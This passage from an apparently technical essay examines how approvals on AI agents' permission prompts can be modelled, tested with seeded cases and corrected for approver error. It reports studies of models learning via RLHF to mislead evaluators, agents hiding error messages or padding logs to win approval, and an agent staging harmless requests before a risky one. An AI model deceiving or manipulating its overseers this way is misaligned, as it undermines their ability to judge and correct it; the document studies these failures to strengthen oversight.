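Correctness barely changed. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

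The story results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw only a shortened version, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The answering model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only whether its argument sounded plausible.

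Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story settings with the full text, using a newer model that could handle it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model showed no sign of exploiting the reward. When they removed the full text, accuracy stayed close to guessing but the exploitation did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result. They also found that roughly a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with human evaluators.

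The critique makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give both models the text they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. A permission prompt that shows `npm test` but not the script it runs partly resembles the flawed setup, because the approver can judge only whether the request sounds plausible. Before using such approvals as a reward, developers should check whether the prompt contained enough information for anyone to answer correctly.

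## Choosing a model of the approver

A developer can train a learned approver to predict what people will click, or can use the clicks to infer what people want and decide requests accordingly. A perfect predictor makes the same mistakes as the people it learned from. Clicks alone don't show which decisions were mistakes, so doing better requires an *approver model*, an assumption about how what the approver wants leads to their decisions.

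Most players in Wauters's browser game approved `npm run analyze`, which sent project data to an outside server. Perhaps they didn't mind sharing the data, or thought the script did something else, or didn't read it. A learned approver should allow the command if players didn't mind and refuse it otherwise. The log looks the same under all three explanations, so choosing between them has to depend on the model of the human approver.

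Researchers study this problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers goals from behavior. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for doing this, which are to imitate an expert and to learn what a person prefers. For imitation, the inferred goals don't have to be the expert's real ones, as long as they produce the right behavior. A learned approver that should refuse what its teachers wrongly approved falls under the second reason, because it needs their real preferences.

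### The noisy-rational model

The usual way to allow for mistakes is the *Boltzmann* or noisy-rational model, in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(*b* × its value). With only two options, this becomes

P(approve) = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(*u* − *t*))).

Here *u* is the value to the person of letting the action run, and *t* is the value of refusing it, so the person is more likely to approve than refuse only when *u* is greater than *t*. Unlike the threshold in signal detection theory, which is a level of suspicion, *t* is a level of value. The constant *b* measures how consistently people choose the better option, from random choice at *b* = 0 towards perfect consistency as *b* grows. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same model to a person who either switches a robot off or lets it continue, which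 is close to denying or approving an action.

Under this model, errors are commonest in close calls. With *b* = 1, people wrongly approve an action 27% of the time if it is worth 1 less than refusing, but only 2% of the time if it is worth 4 less. A developer who sees people approve a request with frequency *q* can run the formula backward:

*u* − *t* = (1/*b*) log(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

Near-unanimous approval therefore implies that people want the action very much. In the earlier invented example, people approved 98.6% of familiar commands and 74.1% of unfamiliar ones. With *b* = 1, the formula gives approving a familiar command a value 4.3 higher than refusing it, and approving an unfamiliar one a value only 1.1 higher, although the familiar commands were five times as likely to be unacceptable.

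Suppose people who knew the effects of a harmful but familiar command would value it at 3 less than refusing. The model predicts that they approve it 5% of the time. If habit makes them approve it 95% of the time, the inferred value is 2.9 more than refusing, which is about the right size but has the wrong sign.

The developer will also be far too confident. Suppose a command is worth either 3 more or 3 less than refusing. Under the model, each approval multiplies the odds that people want the command by about 20, so ten independent approvals multiply them by about ten trillion. If people really approve 99% of wanted commands and 95% of unwanted ones, ten approvals should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

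Real errors may not cluster in close calls. Players in the browser game missed blatantly destructive commands less often than commands that went beyond the task, which fits the model if the destructive commands were more harmful. But they may have been just more obvious and not more harmful, since leaked cloud credentials can do more damage than an erased disk that has a backup. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, which under the formula implies that they wanted to run them. The testers may not have minded, since none of their own files were at risk, but a learned approver that inferred its users' wishes from those clicks would be dangerous.

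### How the model can be wrong

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the approver model and the way people decide. It isn't always harmful. If *b* is really 2 and a developer assumes 1, every inferred value is twice as far from *t* as it should be, but the requests stay in the right order. *MAVRL* (2026) describes a method for learning from several kinds of feedback and includes tests with simulated people who are much noisier, or more or less inclined to stop the agent, than the model assumes. Those tests change a setting that applies to every request, whereas the errors in an approval log probably depend on the request.

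**False beliefs about effects.** An approver who thinks `npm run analyze` only measures the size of a program may approve it to get the measurement. If the command also sends project data to an outside server, a developer who assumes the approver knew this will infer that they wanted to send the data.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs affect feedback in this way. They gave 211 people an understanding of how a simple grid world worked, then ran a randomized trial that used written instructions to change that understanding. The participants' beliefs about the grid world helped explain how the instructions affected their feedback, whether they compared two paths, corrected a path or switched the agent off. Switching the agent off is the closest of these to refusing a request. The trial is good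 evidence that mistaken beliefs affect feedback, but a grid world can't show how often developers misjudge what a command does.

A model of the approver can be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

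The same can happen when an agent asks to delete a whole cache folder. Suppose the approver values refusing at 0, deleting everything at 1 and deleting only the old files at 3, but doesn't realize they could ask for the narrower deletion. With *b* = 1, they approve 73% of the time. If they had considered all three options, they would have chosen to delete everything only 11% of the time. A developer who wrongly assumes the approver considered all three will conclude that the approver prefers deleting everything to deleting only the old files.

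Freedman and colleagues simulated five types of mistake about which options a person was choosing from. The median loss was zero for every type, so most mistakes did no damage. The worst type had an average loss about nine times that of the next worst. It occurs when the person overlooks the best option, and the robot's list includes that option but omits something the person did consider. The person's choice can then be the worst item on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what they want. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, though they drew the options at random and say that this isn't realistic. A developer of an approval system can record which options each prompt displayed, but not which ones the person noticed.

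**A partial view of the agent's behavior.** People may judge what they see sensibly but not see enough. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software and can add text to its command to hide error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. If they take a log without errors as a good sign, training on their feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. The paper adapts the Boltzmann model by replacing the true value of what happened with the value the person expects given what they saw. For a permission prompt, *u* becomes the expected value of the action given the text on the screen.

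Lang and colleagues prove that an agent that learns the wrong behavior from such feedback will have at least one of two faults compared with the best behavior. The proof assumes unlimited data and that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than the best behavior would, and the evaluator overestimates it by more than they would overestimate the best behavior. In *overjustification*, the agent makes its good work more visible at the expense of the work itself, for example by filling the log with detail that the evaluator doesn't want. A coding agent might show the first fault by writing reassuring descriptions of risky commands, and the second by attaching a long justification to every request.

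Modeling the partial view correctly doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose that 0.5% of `npm test` prompts run a harmful script, and that approvers know this. One approver values a harmless run at 1 and a harmful run at −99, while another values both at 0.5. Each expects a value of 0.5 from saying yes, so they approve equally often, and their clicks on that prompt can't show which of them strongly objects to the harmful script. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for what feedback can't determine about an approver's values. In four small simulations where ordinary training failed, modeling the partial view led to the best behavior in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

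Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes the AI did. Approval of a prompt that reads "Run the test suite" would then count in favor of running tests, even if the script did something else. Nobody can specify an approver's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a more general model can suffice if it can represent everything the true model of those beliefs can. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model but have not tried this.

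**Feedback that depends on what the agent did before.** An approver who has watched an agent do 20 things well may approve the next request more readily, and one who has just lost a file may refuse harmless deletions for the rest of the day. Refusals among Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session. If *t* stays fixed and *b* is 1, this fall raises the inferred value of a dangerous command, relative to refusing, from 1.6 to 2.9, as though people had come to want such commands more.

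*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that allow for human error usually assume that the way people decide doesn't change. It studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. If developers also train the AI agent on a person's approvals, the agent could learn to make several harmless requests before a risky one.

### The case for pessimism

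Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that human feedback is an unsafe target for training. His essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One is that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of people's answers therefore includes their errors, and a system that predicts people perfectly will predict higher scores in some cases where they are mistaken. A system that maximizes those scores will seek out such cases.

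The point about prediction is correct for a learned approver that copies clicks. Yudkowsky's conclusion that maximizing human ratings is lethal concerns systems far more powerful than a filter for shell commands. If the errors are regular enough to describe compactly, someone could in principle write that description into the approver model, but it is hard to tell which regularities in the clicks are errors and which are preferences.

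Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that more data would not remove this difficulty. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, he says, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable account of what the person wants. Developers normally choose the model that predicts best, but a perfect predictor only mimics the person. Doing better than the person depends on the model of mistakes, which he says "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing human behavior completely.

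Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. Many approval decisions may fall in such domains. The standard for an acceptable action is the responsible person's informed decision, which is one part of his imaginary table. An auditor can closely approximate that decision for a command that deletes files, but less easily for an action whose consequences take months to appear, such as publishing a statement or changing who has access to a system.

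### Two theorems about small mistakes

No approver model will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. Let *θ* be a list of numbers describing what the person wants, and *θ̂* the developer's estimate of it. Let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more.

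The discouraging theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any set of observed choices and any *ε* > 0, however small, there is a way of deciding for which *D* < *ε* in every situation and the observed choices are the most likely ones, but

‖*θ̂* − *θ*‖² > ½ max ‖*θ*₁ − *θ*₂‖²,

where the maximum is over all possible pairs of descriptions. The squared error can thus exceed half of the largest possible squared error even though the model is almost exactly right.

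To prove this, Hong and colleagues construct a person who is especially likely to choose actions within tiny intervals around the ones in the data, but only if what the person truly wants is far from the developer's estimate. The intervals are so narrow that *D* barely changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't work for bare permission clicks, because a yes-or-no choice has no such intervals.

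The encouraging theorem requires *strong log-concavity*. As *θ* changes, the logarithm of each choice's probability must curve downward at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature *c* > 0. Hong and colleagues explain the idea roughly as follows: if an option loses appeal as *θ* rises, it can't regain its appeal as *θ* rises further. If both the actual and the assumed way of deciding meet this condition, and a single *θ* fits the data best, then

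average ‖*θ̂* − *θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × average *D*.

Halving the mismatch therefore halves the limit on the squared error, so work on better approver models should pay off.

A limit of this kind can still be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues also show that when people have false beliefs about how their actions affect the world, *D* is at most the size of the false belief times a constant. For the grids in their simulations, that constant is at least 75,000.

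The researchers' experiments are more reassuring than the constant. They simulated people who were shortsighted, had false beliefs or were still learning a task, and found that small mismatches between the assumed model and the person produced small errors. They also recorded 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward the imitation, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. But they inferred only one number in this experiment, the position of the landing pad, and they already had the right model to move toward.

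### Whether familiarity bias meets the condition

Familiarity could affect clicks in at least two ways. It could add a fixed bonus to how good a command seems, or it could make people approve a share of familiar prompts without reading them. Only one of these meets the condition. The table shows the approval rates for *b* = 1, with a bonus of 3 in the first case and an approver who doesn't read half the familiar prompts in the second.

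| True value relative to refusing | No bias | Bonus of 3 | Approves half unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 26.9% | 50.9% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

A fixed bonus shifts the Boltzmann curve sideways without changing its shape. Over any limited range of values, the curve remains strongly log-concave, so the encouraging theorem applies. But the theorem limits the damage only from small mismatches, and a bonus of 3 isn't small. A developer who ignores the bonus will overestimate every familiar command by 3. A familiar command worth 1 less than refusing will appear better than an unfamiliar one worth 1 more than refusing.

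Another problem with the constant *c* is that it shrinks when people approve nearly everything, which raises the multiplier 2/*c*. The curvature at approval rate *q* is *b*²*q*(1 − *q*), so with *b* = 1 the multiplier is 8 if approval rates stay close to 50% and about 69 if they stay close to 97%, the overall rate for Claude Code's prompts. Measured by *D*, the difference between 97% and 99% approval is about as small as the difference between 50% and 57%, but it changes the inferred value by 1.1 instead of 0.28.

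Approving prompts unread breaks the condition. As a command gets worse, the approval rate levels off at the share of prompts that the person skips, and the logarithm of the rate becomes convex. In the table's last column, this happens for commands that an attentive approver would pass less than about 41% of the time, which includes all the seriously harmful ones. A command worth 4 less than refusing and one worth 8 less both get about 50% approval, so it is almost impossible to tell from the clicks how bad either is. Under the Boltzmann formula, both appear about as good as refusing. If familiar prompts mostly pass because nobody reads them, the theorem's guarantee does not hold for the seriously harmful commands, which matter most.

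Under the standard in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper, an approver model tolerates a bias only if the biased decisions match what the model would predict for someone with equivalent preferences. If "equivalent" means ranking actions in the same order, the model tolerates a wrong *b* but not a large familiarity bonus. For an approval system, this is a better standard than the distance between *θ̂* and *θ*, because a learned approver with a cut-off depends on the ranking.

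*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) objects to the encouraging theorem more directly. Two descriptions of what a person wants can be numerically close and still rank behaviors in opposite orders, and usually more than one description fits the data equally well. Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and note that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it normally holds. Using a distance that reflects how each description ranks behaviors, they find that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Their results cover long sequences of actions and worst cases, so they don't show that a particular approval system will fail, but they do show that a nearly correct model of the approver isn't necessarily good enough.

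### When a known bias helps

An approver who never makes mistakes can be less informative than one who does. Someone who approves every action worth more than a threshold *t*, and no others, reveals only which side of *t* each action is on. A noisy approver who approves one command 60% of the time and another 95% of the time also reveals that they value the second more.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that noisy-rational behavior can be far more informative than perfectly rational behavior. They also simulated people with biases such as optimism, shortsightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that knew the bias exactly inferred preferences better from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias type, except one based on prospect theory (an account of how people perceive gains and losses).

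A known familiarity bonus could help in the same way. Without it, people would approve a command 0.7% of the time if it were worth 5 less than refusing, and 0.1% of the time if it were worth 7 less. Telling those rates apart takes thousands of decisions. A bonus of 5 raises them to 50% and 12%, which a few dozen decisions can distinguish. But people would also approve harmful commands far more often, so nobody should create a bias for this purpose.

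When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the learner's inferences were sometimes worse than its starting assumptions, so it would have done better with no data. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise. A developer who suspects familiarity bias may therefore do better with a rough correction than with the standard Boltzmann model, if the suspicion is right.

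All of this evidence comes from simulations because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers can't test an inference on real people without knowing what those people want, and finding that out requires assumptions about the biases they are studying. Researchers can't learn this from the log either. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that looking for the simplest joint explanation of one dataset can't recover both what a person wants and how they decide. To estimate the size of a familiarity bonus or the share of prompts that people skip, a developer needs requests whose right answers are known independently of the clicks.

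## Testing whether the errors are patterned

An approval log can't show whether approvers are making mistakes, let alone whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a log shows that people approved 990 of 1,000 requests to run a project's setup script. Both worlds in the table would produce this log.

| | Safe scripts, careful approvers | Often harmful scripts, careless approvers |
| --- | --- | --- |
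| Acceptable requests | 990 | 700 |
| Unacceptable requests | 10 | 300 |
| Acceptable requests approved | 990 | 700 |
| Unacceptable requests approved | 0 | 290 |
| Approvals in the log | 990 | 990 |
| Refusals in the log | 10 | 10 |

The commands, times and clicks can be identical in both worlds. Only the effects of the scripts differ, and the log doesn't record those, so training on it would produce the same learned approver in both. In the second world, that approver would let nearly every harmful setup script run.

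The log is also consistent with many other possibilities. If people approve 99% of acceptable requests and 99% of unacceptable ones, the log will show a 99% approval rate whether none, some or all of the requests are acceptable.

### Why simplicity and more data don't help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why we can't infer what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their clicks. It describes a person by a *reward*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is how the person turns wants into decisions. For any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward, so behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward.

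Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For an approval log, three of the simplest explanations are that the approver wanted exactly what they clicked, that they wanted the opposite and got every decision wrong, and that they wanted nothing and clicked anyway. Describing any of these takes little more than describing the clicks. A realistic explanation also has to specify details such as how strongly familiarity sways people on each type of command. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex, but they support this step with examples rather than a proof. They do prove that every explanation has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite.

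The result means that an observer needs some assumption about what people want or how they err, and can't get it from watching them. More data wouldn't help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do. Preferences can still be known with the right assumption. The definition of an acceptable action is an assumption of this kind, since it treats the responsible person's informed and unhurried decision as correct.

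In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an observer who sees only a person's choices can tell whether that person is biased. Their simulated user repeatedly picks among several options and gradually favors whatever seems to work. A user with a *static* bias misreads results at a fixed rate. For example, a user who overlooks half of all failures behaves exactly like an attentive user in a world where failures are half as common. Biechy and colleagues prove that no analysis of the choices can tell these two users apart, however long the record. In their simulations, standard classifiers did no better than chance.

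The more a user with *confirmation bias* trusts an option, the more of its failures they discount. An observer can expose this bias by making a trusted option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer needed 16 rounds to distinguish the two types well if it dictated the user's choices, and 27 if it didn't. The proof that this works applies only when the bias is strong enough and the user already trusts the option.

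These results are about a mathematical model, and Biechy and colleagues have not tested them on people. Forced failures also don't expose every static bias, such as that of a user who sometimes overlooks successes but never overlooks failures. An approver who overlooks harm makes the opposite mistake, and Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify it.

Seeded cases, which are test requests with known right answers, are another way to tell an inattentive user from an attentive user in a safer world. An observer can't tell the two apart without knowing how often the actions really fail, and the tester knows this because they built the requests.

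### Building the test

The tester should write down what counts as acceptable before looking at any decisions. The standard should name who is responsible for each resource, such as the production database, and what that person would allow. At least two assessors then label each case separately. They should see what the action does, but not what the approver or the learned approver decided. If they disagree after seeing the effects, their disagreement may reflect taste or tolerance for risk, and the tester should leave the case out of the error rates.

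Each case needs a second label for whether a careful reader could have known the right answer from the prompt. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) warns that a sensible decision can score badly against an answer key based on different information. For example, approving `npm test` when the script secretly uploads passwords is a false approval, but the error arises because the prompt doesn't show the upload. That calls for a different remedy than when someone overlooks an upload command in plain view.

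The tester also has to choose which features to compare, such as familiarity, length or position in the session. It is best to choose a few in advance. Someone who checks ten unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level has a 40% chance of finding at least one pattern that isn't there.

Familiarity needs a definition that a program can apply. For instance, a command could count as familiar if the approver has allowed commands with the same first two words at least 20 times in the past month. The test then needs four groups of seeded cases.

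| | Looks familiar | Looks strange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | `npm test`, followed by a second command that uploads saved passwords | An unusual command that uploads saved passwords |
| Safe | `npm test`, followed by a second command that prints the date | `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)`, to free a network port the developer needs |

The commands in the two harmful groups should do similar damage. Otherwise, a difference in approval rates between the groups could reflect how harmful the commands are instead of how familiar they look. Each group also needs many different commands, because a hundred answers to one command measure only how people respond to that command.

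The software should place the cases at random points in ordinary sessions and run nothing when one is approved. Anthropic kept approvals of its test cases from running anything by changing only the text of the prompt. Approvers should agree to the test beforehand without learning which requests are planted. Biechy and colleagues call for consent and low stakes in such tests, and would prohibit made-up outcomes. A tester therefore shouldn't tell a developer that an approved command destroyed their files when it didn't.

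Seeded cases are artificial, so the tester should also have the assessors label a random sample of real requests from each group, including refused ones. Harmful requests may be too rare for this sample to measure false approvals well, but it can show whether people refuse strange-looking safe commands at work. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined court cases that seemed alike in the data but ended differently, and traced the differences to errors on forms, crimes in other counties that the database didn't cover, and details that only the judge had seen. Some apparent patterns in an approval log will have similar causes, so it helps to store the whole prompt with each decision.

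### How many cases

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the refusal rates in two groups, and *p̄* their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late in one. Telling those rates apart takes 106 cases per group.

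| Refusal rates to tell apart | Cases per group |
| --- | --- |
| 20% and 5% | 76 |
| 50% and 30% | 93 |
| 17% and 5% | 106 |
| 5% and 1% | 285 |
| 17% and 10% | 373 |

Four groups of 106 cases make 424. If 20 developers each answer 50 prompts a day and the software adds two seeded cases per 100 prompts, the test takes about 21 working days.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent, but one person's answers tend to be alike. Suppose the two groups of cases go to different people, each person answers five cases, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2. The test then needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many cases, or 191 per group. Giving everyone cases from every group is better, because a generally strict person then raises the refusal rate in all the groups.

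A group with no observed errors may still have an error rate above zero. An approver with a true error rate of 1% would get through 300 cases without an error about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so after 300 cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. After only 30 such cases, the limit is nearly 10%, which is far too high for actions such as deleting a production database.

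Suppose a test with 106 cases per group gave these invented results.

| | Looks familiar | Looks strange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful cases refused | 18 (17%) | 53 (50%) |
| Safe cases refused | 1 (1%) | 9 (8%) |

With harmful cases alone, approvers would seem to judge strange commands better. But they also refuse more of the strange commands that are safe. Their sensitivity, *d*′, is about 1.4 in both columns, so they tell harmful from safe about equally well and simply need more evidence before refusing something familiar. (With a single refusal in one cell, this estimate is rough.)

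The tester can run the same 424 cases through the learned approver. If it refuses far fewer of the familiar harmful cases than of the strange ones, it has probably learned the same pattern. Because a model doesn't tire, the tester can add more cases and check many more features than with people. None of the test cases should appear in the model's training data.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Checking real decisions against what happened afterwards can't replace the seeded cases, because a refused action never runs and nobody sees its result. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as *verification bias*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it distorts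 estimates of a test's accuracy when only some patients have the definitive examination.

Outcomes can help evaluate a learned approver where it is stricter than people, but not where it is more lenient, because the actions people rejected were never taken. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to refuse loans that the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants whom the officers had turned down and the model would have accepted.

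D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the resulting uncertainty. Suppose people refused 30 of 1,000 requests and a learned approver would allow 20 of those 30. A false approval adds 100 penalty points and a false denial adds 1. On those 20 requests, the learned approver does 2,000 points worse than people if all the actions are unacceptable and 20 points better if all are acceptable. Disagreement over 2% of the requests is therefore enough to leave it unclear whether people or the learned approver do better.

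Ben-Michael and colleagues also show that a randomized trial can do better when people make the final decision in both arms. If half the approvers see an AI recommendation and half don't, researchers can calculate the exact difference between the two groups' error rates, weighted by how serious each type of error is, even though nobody sees what the refused actions would have done. This requires that an action's outcome depend only on whether it ran, not on who or what decided.

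*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients whose recovery nobody could observe. Outcomes are often easier to check in software, because a tester can run a refused command in a sealed copy of the system. That doesn't work for an email whose effect depends on the recipient.

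Bad outcomes are also harder to identify from approval logs than from bail records. Courts record who fails to appear, but the harm from an approved command can stay hidden for a long time. Even when no harm appears, the action may have been unacceptable because the agent overreached.

### Finding mistakes from outcomes anyway

Economists have nevertheless found systematic mistakes in records with missing outcomes. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer used an algorithm to predict emergency patients' risk of a heart attack, then examined which patients doctors chose to test. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained little from the test. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. General overcaution would explain the first mistake but not the second, so the two together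 suggest errors of judgment. Doctors seemed to give too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer could examine untested patients because the patients' later health problems appeared in medical records. They still had to rule out good reasons for the doctors' decisions that the records didn't show, so they also used differences in testing rates that had little to do with the patients. Rambachan's 2022 working paper mentions one source of such differences, staffing constraints that change how often doctors test on different days of the week. Like similar studies, Mullainathan and Obermeyer's assumes that the doctor's costs and benefits are the same for every patient.

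Rambachan's (2024) *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* states the assumptions needed to detect mistakes and applies them to bail judges in New York City. Without assumptions, any set of decisions could be free of mistakes, because the judge might weigh the harm of a wrong decision differently for every kind of defendant, or might have private information that perfectly predicts who will return to court. Two restrictions make mistakes detectable. Some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, must affect only the judge's estimate of risk and not how the judge weighs the harm of a wrong decision. There must also be a limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to return.

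Rambachan gets that limit from lenient judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release some of the kinds of people strict judges detain. A judge has *misranked* defendants if a group they released failed to return more often than a group they detained could have. No private information or consistent preference of the permitted kind can justify that.

The same reasoning works for approvals. Suppose a lenient approver allows 98 of 100 unfamiliar commands, and one of the 98 turns out to be harmful. Even if both refused commands were harmful, at most 3 in 100 unfamiliar commands are. A strict approver who receives the same mix refuses 40 of every 100, so at most 3 of those 40, or 7.5%, are harmful. If 10% of the familiar commands that the strict approver allows turn out to be harmful, they are approving riskier commands than the unfamiliar ones they refuse, and have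 misranked the two types. This assumes that a harmful command does as much damage whether or not it looks familiar, and that refusing a safe command is equally bad in either case.

The working paper tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 20% to 32% of them misranked defendants, depending on which characteristics could affect the judges' preferences. These are lower limits, because a judge can make mistakes without failing the test. The judges' estimates of risk varied too little between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Case assignment passed a statistical check for randomness overall, but not for young Black defendants.

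The working paper also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who misranked defendants. Replacing them only where they made systematic mistakes never did worse than leaving the decisions to them, but replacing them everywhere sometimes did, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against detention.

An approval log rarely meets these conditions. Developers usually answer their own agent's requests, so a lenient developer and a strict one may see quite different commands. A company with a shared approval queue could assign requests at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives conditions under which differences between decision-makers identify a classifier's error exactly, and bounds on the error when those conditions fail. But the approvers must differ in what they approve. If everyone refuses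 a type of command, nobody sees its results, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that consistent decisions are not necessarily correct.

The method also needs a lot of data. The New York records contained 134,062 combinations of characteristics, with about four cases each, so Rambachan grouped defendants by predicted risk. Most companies will find it easier to seed a few hundred cases than to collect enough real requests with known harms.

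### Ways the test can mislead

Approvers may recognize seeded cases and refuse them for that reason, which would make their measured catch rate too high. Recognition can also create a false pattern. Suppose approvers catch 10% of harmful requests, whether familiar-looking or strange-looking, but also recognize 5% of the familiar-looking seeded cases and 30% of the strange-looking ones as plants. If they refuse every case they recognize, the measured catch rates would be 14.5% and 37%. They would also refuse about 30% of the strange-looking safe cases, which would look like fear of the unfamiliar. The tester can ask approvers afterwards which requests seemed planted, and mix in some real requests to see how often they are guessing.

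Seeding also makes harmful requests more common, which makes people more likely to refuse. The attentive approver from the earlier calculation catches 44% of harmful requests when 0.1% of requests are harmful. Adding one harmful seeded case per 100 prompts raises the proportion of harmful requests to about 1.1%, and if the approver noticed and adjusted fully, they would catch about 85%. With one harmful case per 1,000 prompts, the catch rate would rise only to 58%, but the test by 20 developers would take about 212 working days instead of 21. A real approver probably adjusts less, especially without learning which answers were wrong, so the tester should hold back the results until the end. Even then, the measured catch rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

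Assessors can share the approvers' blind spots. If they judge a real request by reading the same prompt, they will approve the same innocent-looking script, and the test will count the false approval as correct. As with approvers, high agreement between assessors doesn't rule this out. It helps if assessors can see what the command does and if one of them comes from outside the team.

Testers know the right answer to a seeded case because they wrote it, but their blind spots can still affect which cases they think to write. A team that has never considered package downloads as a way to steal data won't seed a harmful download. Past incidents are a good source of cases because each one involved something that somebody missed.

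## Correcting the labels

An auditor can use seeded cases to estimate how often approvers pass unacceptable requests (*f*) and refuse acceptable ones (*d*). A developer can then use these rates to correct the decisions already in the log. Every correction requires assumptions about the errors, and a correction that allows error rates to vary more between requests and people needs more cases with known answers.

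### Constant error rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that the developer knows *f* and *d*, that both are the same for every request, and that they sum to less than 1. One of their corrections changes the penalty used in training. Let *L*₁ be the model's penalty if a request is acceptable and *L*₀ its penalty if the request isn't. An approval in the log then counts as

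((1 − *f*)*L*₁ − *d* *L*₀)/(1 − *d* − *f*),

and a refusal counts as

((1 − *d*)*L*₀ − *f* *L*₁)/(1 − *d* − *f*).

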